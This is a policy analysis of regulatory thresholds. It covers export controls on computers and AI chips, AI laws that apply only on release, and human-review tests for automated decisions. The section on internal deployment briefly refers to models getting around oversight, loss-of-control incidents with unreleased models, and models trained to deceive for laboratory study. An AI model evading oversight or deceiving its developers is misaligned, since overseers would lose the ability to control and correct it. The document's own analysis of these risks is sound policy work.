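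The increases were also uneven. The limit for civilian buyers stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and then rose twelvefold in eighteen months.

### Following the market

Officials chose these numbers mainly based on what they thought they could still control. In August 2000 they expected a machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The law also required the president to tell Congress about every militarily significant use of computers up to the new limit. GAO found only 22 such uses in the president's report, but counted 172 in a study that the Defense Department already had.

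Engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A computer of that power was just as useful for designing aircraft in 2000 as a decade earlier, but by then the government could not keep anyone from getting one. The limit had drifted from a proxy for danger to a measure of which computing power was still scarce.

Advances in technology do not explain every increase, though. The Bureau of Export Administration (1996) justified its changes partly by pointing to computers that would become widely available within two years. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on a study from September 1998, found that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries. Those countries apparently could not buy computers above even 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers without restrictions. The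 1996 increase therefore seems to have been driven more by trade policy than by an unavoidable spread of faster computers.

### Thirty-two ordinary processors

By the end of the decade, buyers could network ordinary computers into a cluster instead of buying a supercomputer. Software divides a large calculation into parts that the computers run at the same time. A Commerce Department advisory committee reported in May 1999 that clusters of off-the-shelf parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, ten times the civilian limit then in force. This speed was also two and a half times the limit of August 2000. Linking the computers added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

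Officials chose 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 because the Defense Department thought relatively unskilled people could build a cluster of that power from uncontrolled machines. That was equivalent to 32 ordinary processors (Pentium IIIs), according to the White House's *Telephone Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta* (2001).

Changing the number could not solve this, because the limit applied to one machine at a time and a buyer's computing power depended on the total. If the government raised the limit to match the best clusters, users could add more machines. If it lowered the limit far enough to cover the individual machines in a cluster, it would have to require licenses for personal computers that manufacturers sold by the million.

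Clusters were unsuited to calculations that cannot be divided into parts, and too slow for some others, such as those used on a battlefield. Commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. The limit may therefore have kept some useful machines from foreign militaries even after 1999. But the White House's *Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001) concluded that no meaningful or effective way to control computer hardware remained, and said that the administration would prefer to remove most of the controls.

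### Why MTOPS lasted until 2006

A classified government study warned in 1994 that advances in computing would seriously weaken the controls by the turn of the century. MTOPS nevertheless remained in use for more than five years after the White House declared it inadequate.

One reason was a law that Congress passed in 1997. It required exporters to notify the government before shipping computers above a given MTOPS level to tier 3 countries. The president could raise that level only six months after reporting the change to Congress, a wait that Congress cut to 60 days in 2000. Clinton's officials thought the law required them to keep some MTOPS limit, and asked Congress to repeal it. The House rejected a repeal by 217 to 207 in May 2003.

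There was also no agreed replacement for MTOPS. Counting processors would have been simpler, but engineers could not agree on what counts as one processor. Industry representatives warned that designers would find ways around any standard performance test. The Commerce Department's advisers studied three alternatives, but none would have dealt with clusters. Some people defended MTOPS as imperfect but better than no measure at all.

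In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted a replacement formula called Adjusted Peak Performance. The United States put it into effect in April 2006. The formula counts only high-precision arithmetic of the kind used in scientific simulations, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. At a peak of one trillion operations a second, a vector supercomputer would score 0.9 trillion and need a license, while an ordinary machine would score 0.3 trillion and not need one.

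The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained that MTOPS had overstated the scientific power of cheap processors by as much as a factor of two and arguably understated that of vector machines. A limit set in MTOPS therefore covered some machines it should not have and arguably missed others. The new formula did not stop people from building clusters, and officials did not expect it to. When they set the limit, Chinese clusters were already among the world's 500 fastest computers, and they concentrated on specialized machines they could still control.

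Congress had not repealed the 1997 law when the president sent Congress the required report and changed the formula, so Clinton's officials may have read the law too strictly. The 2006 rule also dealt with an old 500-MTOPS figure in a section on how long license reviews could take. Officials had raised the main limit several times but had repeatedly overlooked this one.

### Chips built to fit the rules

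The chip controls of October 2022 measured something that MTOPS had left out. Developers train large AI models on thousands of linked chips, so the rule considered how fast a chip could exchange data with others as well as how fast it could calculate. It required a license for China only if a chip reached both limits:

- The processing score had to be at least 4,800. This is the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
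- The chip's connections had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes a second. To make the A800, Nvidia kept the processing speed and cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. It did much the same to the more powerful H100, cutting its link speed from 900 to 400 to make the H800. A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so neither redesigned chip needed one. The slower links were not much of an obstacle, since DeepSeek was able to train V3, the base model for R1-Zero, on 2,048 H800s.

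The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its revision on October 17, 2023. The revision dropped the test for link speed, so a processing score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a license. The revised rule covered the A800 and H800 because Nvidia had not reduced their processing speed. *The governance misspecification problem* reports that the revision took effect in less than a week, while Quartz (2026) reports that the bureau dates the license requirement to November 2023. The two dates are compatible because the rule generally took effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia to apply it to its data center chips immediately.

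The revision also set lower limits that depended on a chip's size, to stop companies from selling several smaller chips in place of one large one. For chips as large as Nvidia's, the lowest limit was a score of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. It had fast links and could read from memory faster than the H100. Memory speed matters more than processing speed when a trained model is generating answers, but the rule did not measure it.

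In December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around an export limit and enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The government did not require a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China until April 2025.

### The same limit with a different answer

After April 2025, the main changes came from policy. In July, the government told Nvidia that it would grant licenses for the H20 after all. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licenses, according to the Associated Press's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

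The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on January 15, 2026. Officials had presumed they would deny licenses for such chips. They now consider each application to export from the United States to China on its merits if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory runs at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule gives as an example, scores about 20,900, and its memory runs at 6,000 gigabytes a second. As in August 2000, officials seem to have set the limit just above an existing product.

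The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the limit of 4,800, and Tom's Hardware puts its performance at roughly six times that of the H20. It had not become an ordinary product that anyone could buy. Exporters still need a license for it, so the trigger has not changed. The government changed only how it handles license applications, which it can do without any drift, design-around or reinterpretation of the limit.

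The rule does address one problem that made the MTOPS limits fail. It caps shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States, so for the first time there is a limit on the total as well as on each chip. The permitted total is still large. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cap would allow about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent.

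Buyers can also work around conditions other than a chip's power. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that the license requirement covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, after reports that some might have obtained Nvidia's top chips through countries such as Malaysia.

### What speed did and did not achieve

The Commerce Department could change a numerical limit quickly, both for supercomputers and later for chips. The supercomputer licensing limit of 85,000 MTOPS took effect nine days after the White House announced it, without any public comment period. Replacing MTOPS as the measure took years, because officials thought that Congress had prescribed it and nobody could agree on another. No statute required the department to measure link speed when it restricted chips in 2022, so it could drop that test a year later.

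Even so, the October 2023 revision came after about a year of A800 and H800 sales, and the H20 could be exported without a license for well over a year after that. A new rule affects only future shipments, so chips already delivered keep working.

Slow revision of the limits had cost computer makers some sales, since they had to wait for permission to export machines that had become common. The losses were probably modest, because tier 3 countries made up only 5 to 10 percent of their sales. Fast revision cost Nvidia more. When the government restricted the H20, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Nvidia incurred some of that loss because it had designed the H20 to fall 32 points below a limit that officials had already moved once. The H200 rule adds expenses, including tests by an independent American laboratory before each shipment.

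## Does a law triggered by release cover a model used only inside the company?

Many AI laws impose their main duties when a model leaves the company that trained it, much as export limits apply when a chip leaves the country. Their coverage of models used only by the company's own staff varies by jurisdiction. California and New York cover such models in part, because their legislatures wrote rules for internal use as well as release. The EU's AI Act probably covers a good deal of internal use, but no court has confirmed this, and companies have credible arguments against it based on the text. In Congress, one of the three main bills of late 2026 would have the government test a model before its developer uses it internally, while another seems to apply only when the developer wants to release the model.

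### Why product law starts at the sale

Product safety law usually starts to apply when a product enters the market, because the product can then hurt anyone who buys it, not just the people developing it, and because officials can easily observe that moment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces recent AI laws to this tradition, which treats development and use as separate phases and assumes that the danger comes mainly from use by outsiders.

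Neither assumption fits a company that uses its strongest model to write software and run experiments. The model can do useful work while engineers are still training it, and the version that employees use may be more dangerous than the one customers eventually get. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. They may also let an internal model read the company's code, change working systems and start training runs. If the model helps to design its successor, its faults could affect later models.

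Regulators in some other industries step in earlier. American nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

### Models at work before their release

Developers describe some of their internal use in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and testing. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, collects more recent examples. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the last stage of training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". It also used versions of Opus 4.7 "substantially internally before deploying it". OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.5 card that it used a pre-final version internally. The evaluation group METR estimated that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were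 on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Although two months is short, a law that applies only from release misses that period for every model, and a company has the most reason to use its newest model.

Models that are never released are harder to document, because developers generally publish a system card when they release something. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained to the Senate that companies had not been fully transparent about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". They asked for testing before developers deploy models "both internally and externally". An advocacy letter is weak evidence of how common such models are, but few people outside the companies could provide better evidence. Google DeepMind disclosed one case of internal use in May 2025, when it announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent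 that had already made Google's data centers and the training of the agent's underlying models more efficient.

### The word "extensively"

Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026:

- the EU's AI Act, together with a voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply
- California's SB 53
- New York's RAISE Act
- the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025

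They found the same three gaps in all the texts. It was unclear how far the rules covered internal use, developers assessed their systems at fixed points although the systems kept changing, and regulators lacked the information to check for themselves. Their evidence is the wording of the texts, and they report no case in which a company escaped a duty through these gaps.

The Senate bill defined "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". A company with a powerful internal model would arguably still have had to hand over code and training data on request. But the bill enforced its rules by prohibiting deployment, which would not have deterred a company that had no plans to deploy.

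California and New York also define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so the report required for a new model is not due while the model is used only inside the company. Both states separately require a large developer to publish an account of how it assesses catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must review its assessments when it decides to "deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", and must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of internal use every quarter.

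Neither law defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of employees who use the model, the hours it runs, or how much of its work the company accepts. Anthropic's staff adopted Opus 4.6 gradually, so an official would struggle to say on which day their provisional use became extensive.

Kwon and Casper treat the word as the threshold for internal-use duties in general, but by their own account of the statutes, it seems to govern only the review. The later quarterly summaries and incident reports do not depend on it. Its vagueness therefore weakens only the review, the one check that should happen before a company starts using a model.

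The word appears to remain in California's law, where the first official recommendations for new definitions are not due until January 2027. New York amended its act in March 2026, after the date of the comparison, so its exact wording may have changed. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with a similar structure, omits the word in its July 2026 text. It requires developers to explain how they decide whether "to internally utilize" a model, and on its face this requirement covers any internal use.

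California's legislature deliberately reduced public disclosure about internal use. The *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a committee report, lists amendments that took risk assessments of internal models out of the public disclosures and replaced them with the confidential summaries. Other amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. This matters more for internal models than for released ones, because insiders may be the only people who can report a problem.

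A law that leaves "deploy" undefined might cover internal use without mentioning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 enacted and proposed texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. The newer American definitions exclude that reading because they require a third party. An older Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, covered only models "accessible to users in the United States". This looks like a plain release test, but a developer's employees in the United States are arguably users too.

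### Models that keep changing where officials cannot see them

A model used only inside a company is under less pressure to stay stable between versions than a product with customers. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a developer assesses in January. Throughout February, engineers fine-tune it daily and connect it to new tools. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the developer's own criteria. California and New York would learn of the changes in the next quarterly summary. Europe's code of practice calls for an update whenever a model's abilities change materially, for instance because it gains tools or inference compute, but the developer decides what is material.

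Officials also have to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. The 2025 Senate bill would have let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (a model's parameters) from any covered developer. The department would have needed to know which companies had trained which models to identify those developers, and it had no power to demand that information from companies it did not already know were covered.

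New York solves part of this problem by requiring large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services and renew every two years. California has no such register. The New York register shows which companies the law covers, but not which models they run internally. New York's law also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, so it may not cover a model that stays on a company's premises in California.

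Incident reports give officials some information after something has gone wrong. New York requires them within 72 hours and California within 15 days, but both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The quarterly summaries need not include the underlying test data, and neither state has a way to check them independently. In Europe, developers must give officials a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market, but for a purely internal model, officials mainly receive a general description of the developer's safety procedures.

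### "Placing on the market" and "putting into service"

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A system consists of one or more models together with the software, tools and permissions that let them act. Article 2 applies the Act to companies "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but it mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. The omission of "putting into service" matters because the duties concerning systemic risk apply to models.

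Internal systems are the easier case because the Act defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an internal coding agent to staff in a European office seems to do this.

Pistillo's best argument for covering internal models relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Under the recital, when a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". A model without tools or an interface can do very little, so nearly every useful internal model will be part of a system. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weak, specialized models but leave out those built on the most capable ones.

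Pistillo also considers a broader argument that a company's use of a model in its own business might count as "placing on the market", because the term includes supplying a model for use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The European Commission's guidelines seem to support this, since their examples include a model used for "internal processes". But Pistillo doubts that the term is this broad, because it would then mean almost the same as "putting into service".

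A company resisting coverage would start with Article 2, where legislators wrote "putting into service" for systems but left it out for models in the same sentence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Under Recital 97, the duties for models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the recital only in a footnote, but it looks like the most serious obstacle to his conclusion.

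How much that sentence excludes depends on what the model does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that AI was generating about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Such a model would be hard to call inessential to Anthropic's products. Elon Musk has said that his company's model Grok will read every post on his social network to choose what people see, which could affect their rights even if they never use Grok. A model that only proposes experiments, at a company that sells nothing, could well be exempt. So coverage in Europe may depend on how heavily a company relies on its model, much as it does under California's term "extensively".

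The Act more likely than not covers a commercial developer whose European staff use a powerful internal model in their daily work. This is less certain for models than for systems, because the conclusion about models depends on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

Whether the Act applies could depend as much on where a model is used as on the Act's wording. A developer that kept a model away from its European offices would avoid "own use in the Union". But the Act also applies to foreign companies when a system's output "is used in the Union", so it might still cover a developer that sent the model's research results to European colleagues. It probably wouldn't cover a company that kept both the model and its output in the United States.

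These arguments matter less if the developer later sells the model in Europe, because companies that sign the code of practice agree to assess and reduce risks "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes the months before release. The uncertainty is greatest for models that are never released.

### Exceptions for research

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. If a company uses model A to design model B, the work on B is exempt until the company releases B or starts using it. Model A is already in use, so it is not exempt, even though the company uses it for research.

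Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act might exempt a model used only inside the company. It covers systems and models that a developer builds and uses specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that the company's lawyers also use would not qualify, because research is not its sole purpose. Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems used for research stay under the Act.

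The developer could build a system around model A and use that system only for research. Pistillo leaves open whether the exception would then apply, because its wording refers to "AI systems or AI models", and the system would meet the test even if the model did not. If courts applied the exception, a company could avoid the Act by putting its general-purpose model into a system reserved for research.

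The Act does not define "scientific" either. Pistillo draws on the EU's regulation of chemicals, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from work to develop a product or scale up its production. By analogy, the exception would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to behave deceptively so that they can study it in the laboratory, but not an internal model used to improve the training methods behind the company's products.

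Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and the EU's data protection law treats technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A developer would cite both to argue for a broad exception. It would still have to show that science was the model's only purpose, which is difficult for a company that uses its discoveries in its next product.

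### Release to a few selected partners

Suppose a developer lets a dozen companies use a new model to look for security flaws in their own software, and offers it to nobody else. In California and New York this is probably deployment, because the definition requires a third party but sets no minimum number. If some of the companies are in the EU, the developer has probably also placed the model on the EU market, since supplying a model free of charge can still be a commercial activity. If all of them are American, the developer could argue that it has not.

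The FRONTIER Act's July text makes the question harder by excluding access that a developer gives a third party "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". The exception is sensible, because without it a developer would have to meet its release duties before letting outside experts test a model's safety. But the dozen companies would presumably report the model's mistakes as they worked, so the developer could describe the whole program as an evaluation. In this example the partners are mainly protecting their own software, so deployment seems the better description. A program in which partners did some real work and a lot of formal testing would be harder to classify.

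If a law is triggered only by release, a broad exception for evaluation could let a model do substantial work for outsiders without triggering any duties. The exception matters less if the law also imposes duties for internal use, because the developer is probably using the model itself and would have those duties anyway.

### The bills before Congress

None of the federal proposals is law yet. They choose different events to start their duties:

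| Proposal | What starts the main duties | A model used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Training a model above 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending tests for most duties | Safety plans and audits cover it, and the government can suspend its use in an emergency |
| MONITOR Act | Wanting to release an advanced model | Apparently needs no approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external deployment | The government tests it before use |
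| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | A request from federal evaluators | The developer may have to supply data on how far AI is doing its AI research |

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish and follow a safety plan for all its frontier models and pay for an annual independent audit. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident even if no one has been harmed.

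The bill's revenue test could let some models used only internally escape the safety plans and audits. A developer counts as large only if it has more than $50 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in spending on AI. A company that releases nothing may have little to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, mentions SSI, a company worth $32 billion with about 320 words on its website. If such a company earned almost nothing, it could spend billions on an internal model without having to write a safety plan under the bill. California's $500 million revenue test has the same problem.

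The emergency power would still apply, because it covers frontier developers of any size. This improved on a June draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes required $50 million in revenue before a company counted as a frontier developer. However, the July text lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not bring in smaller models that better algorithms had made just as capable. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and its details may have changed.

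Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. On that description, a company that never seeks to release its model does not need approval. Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to overseeing AI "development", so other provisions may cover unreleased models.

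The SAFE AI Act covers unreleased models. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, internal or external. Officials could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, described its purpose more narrowly. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy as saying that developers should show they have done their homework "before those systems go into wide use". The final text could still move toward that narrower purpose.

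Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency powers would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the testing of internal models would probably begin in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date of March 2028 for a fully automated AI researcher.

The fourth proposal is much more modest. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation request developers' own measurements of how much AI contributes to building new models. The center would not have to wait for a release, but the bill's summary describes monitoring but no power to stop anything.

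### The burden on ordinary research

Researchers train many models that are never used for anything important. If each one needed a report or a government test before anyone in the company could use it, the law would slow down a lot of harmless work. Kwon and Casper accept that a poorly chosen trigger could discourage useful experiments, and that detailed reports about unreleased models contain trade secrets.

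They reply that developers already do safety and security work before releasing a model, and should do the same for a comparable model they use themselves. Regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already handle confidential information without publishing it. The reply is convincing for a finished model that is close to release, since the developer would only be doing the same tests a couple of months earlier. It is weaker for a series of snapshots like those of Opus 4.6, because fully testing each one could take longer than the company would use it, and because early use by staff is one way to find a model's faults.

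A law could instead impose duties when an internal model does work that the company relies on, gains access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs with reduced safeguards. Most experiments would then be exempt. But regulators would have to depend on the developer's account of what a model was doing, so Kwon and Casper also suggest limiting the total inference compute that a model uses inside the company. Toby Ord's objection that inference totals vary from customer to customer has less force when the company is the only customer. An inference limit would separate a brief experiment from a model doing the work of hundreds of engineers, but it would miss a model that needed only a few hours to do serious damage.

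## When does a human's involvement keep an automated decision outside the law?

Some laws apply only when a machine makes a decision by itself, regardless of where the model runs or how much computation was used to train it. Lawmakers assume that a person involved in the decision will notice the machine's mistakes. A company or an army can try to stay outside these laws by adding someone who approves almost everything the machine proposes.

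How well a human's involvement keeps an automated decision outside the law depends on the law's wording. Relying on human involvement has become risky under European data protection law, because the EU's highest court asks how heavily a decision relies on the machine. In New York City, employers largely judge for themselves whether the law covers their hiring software. A car can do nearly all the driving and stay outside the strictest rules as long as a driver is supposed to watch it. American policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgment but does not define how much.

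### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a job would usually qualify. A company may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if a law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

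If a clerk has to click "approve" before each refusal goes out, the company can argue that the decision was not solely automated, so neither the restriction nor the safeguards apply. But Europe's data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines from 2018 that a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

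Courts have sometimes taken the same view. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court ruled that Uber had not shown their part in the decisions to be much more than symbolic.

### A credit score that was already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down a loan applicant known in the case as OQ, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. An administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, whose decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is now the leading judgment on Article 22.

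SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court rejected this, as the National Law Review explains, and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to make a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the most important fact was that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Having bank staff involved made no difference if they nearly always followed the score.

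The court worried that treating the score as mere preparation for the lender's decision would leave a gap in protection. The lender would be responsible for the decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA would know but owe the applicant no explanation. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

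The court did not find that scores always determine what banks do, and PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* notes that national courts have to settle this case by case. Hoffmann (2023), in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“*, adds that the judgment left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores is clearly drawing strongly on the scores. A bank that rejects 70 might be weighing other facts, or it might have added a second criterion, such as income, that usually leads to the same decision as the score. The bank's records would settle the question, but the applicant does not have them.

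DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied this reasoning beyond credit, to AI systems that prepare decisions for people to make. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter would be one example.

### Rewriting Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, the simplification program that also amended the AI Act. Under the proposal, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if it meets one of the conditions. A company could also treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would end a prohibition that has limited exceptions and turn human intervention into a formality.

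National governments restored the wording of a right in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May, but the draft still appears to let a company automate a decision that a human could have made. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed their negotiating position on October 21, but this has not changed the law. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, explains that negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February.

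Both the Commission's proposal and the May draft keep the word "solely", so a company could still argue that a clerk's approval takes a decision outside the article. Under the Commission's version, a company would have less reason to use a clerk to disguise an automated decision, because it could lawfully admit to automating it. It would then owe the applicant the safeguards, but these mostly help people who know the decision was automated and are willing to complain.

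Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the trigger. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act of 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", which makes it harder to avoid the law by adding a token reviewer. However, the act also lifted the general restriction on automated decisions unless they use sensitive data such as health records, so the restriction now covers fewer decisions despite the better definition.

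### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 was one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have it audited, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

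RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes part of the law's definition, which starts broadly with any "computational process" derived from machine learning, statistics or similar methods. The tool must produce a score, classification or recommendation, and the employer must use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, a score that a recruiter relies on heavily would count. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a guide for employers, describes the law in these terms.

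The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection chose a narrower reading in its 2023 rules. A tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgment

Suppose an employer gives a software score 33 percent of the weight, an interview 34 percent and work experience 33 percent. The law doesn't cover the tool, because the score is not the heaviest criterion, unless the employer also uses it to overrule the others. Moving two percentage points from the interview to the score would bring the tool under the law. This threshold comes from the enforcing agency's reinterpretation of the law, which gave employers an easy way to design their hiring process to avoid it. Nobody outside the company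 can see the weights, and a recruiter may in practice give the score far more weight than the written policy does.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for signs of compliance, as a job applicant might. The students found published audits from 18 employers (4.6 percent) and the required notices from 13 (3.3 percent). An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its recruiters' involvement keeps the software outside the law's definition, or may be ignoring the law. The study's title refers to the fact that an outsider cannot tell which of these employers are breaking the law.

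The published audits were also suspiciously favorable. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most often selected group. If software selects 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool, or decided that the law did not cover it, and published nothing.

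New York's State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called it "ineffective". The city had found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

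Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. Better inspections should catch employers that openly use a covered tool without an audit. They will be less effective against employers that rely on the weighting rule, because an inspector would need internal records of how recruiters reached their decisions.

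### California's definition of a real reviewer

California's privacy agency narrowed its trigger after businesses objected. Its draft rules of November 2024 covered technology that makes a decision, replaces a human decision or "substantially facilitates" one, for instance by producing a score that a manager uses as a key factor. The final rules, approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. By January 2027, businesses that use this technology for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing must notify people, explain how it works and in many cases let them opt out.

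Unlike New York City, California defines what the human must do. Technology substantially replaces a decision-maker if a business uses its output without human involvement, and a person's involvement counts only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews the output together with any other information relevant to the decision
- has the authority to make or change the decision

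The clerk who clicks "approve" without opening the file would fail the second condition. A manager who reads the file and then follows the score 99 times out of 100 would probably pass, although under the SCHUFA judgment the score itself might count as the decision. California examines what the reviewer does, while the European court examined how far the outcome depended on the machine. A company can more easily control what the reviewer does, by writing instructions and training its staff.

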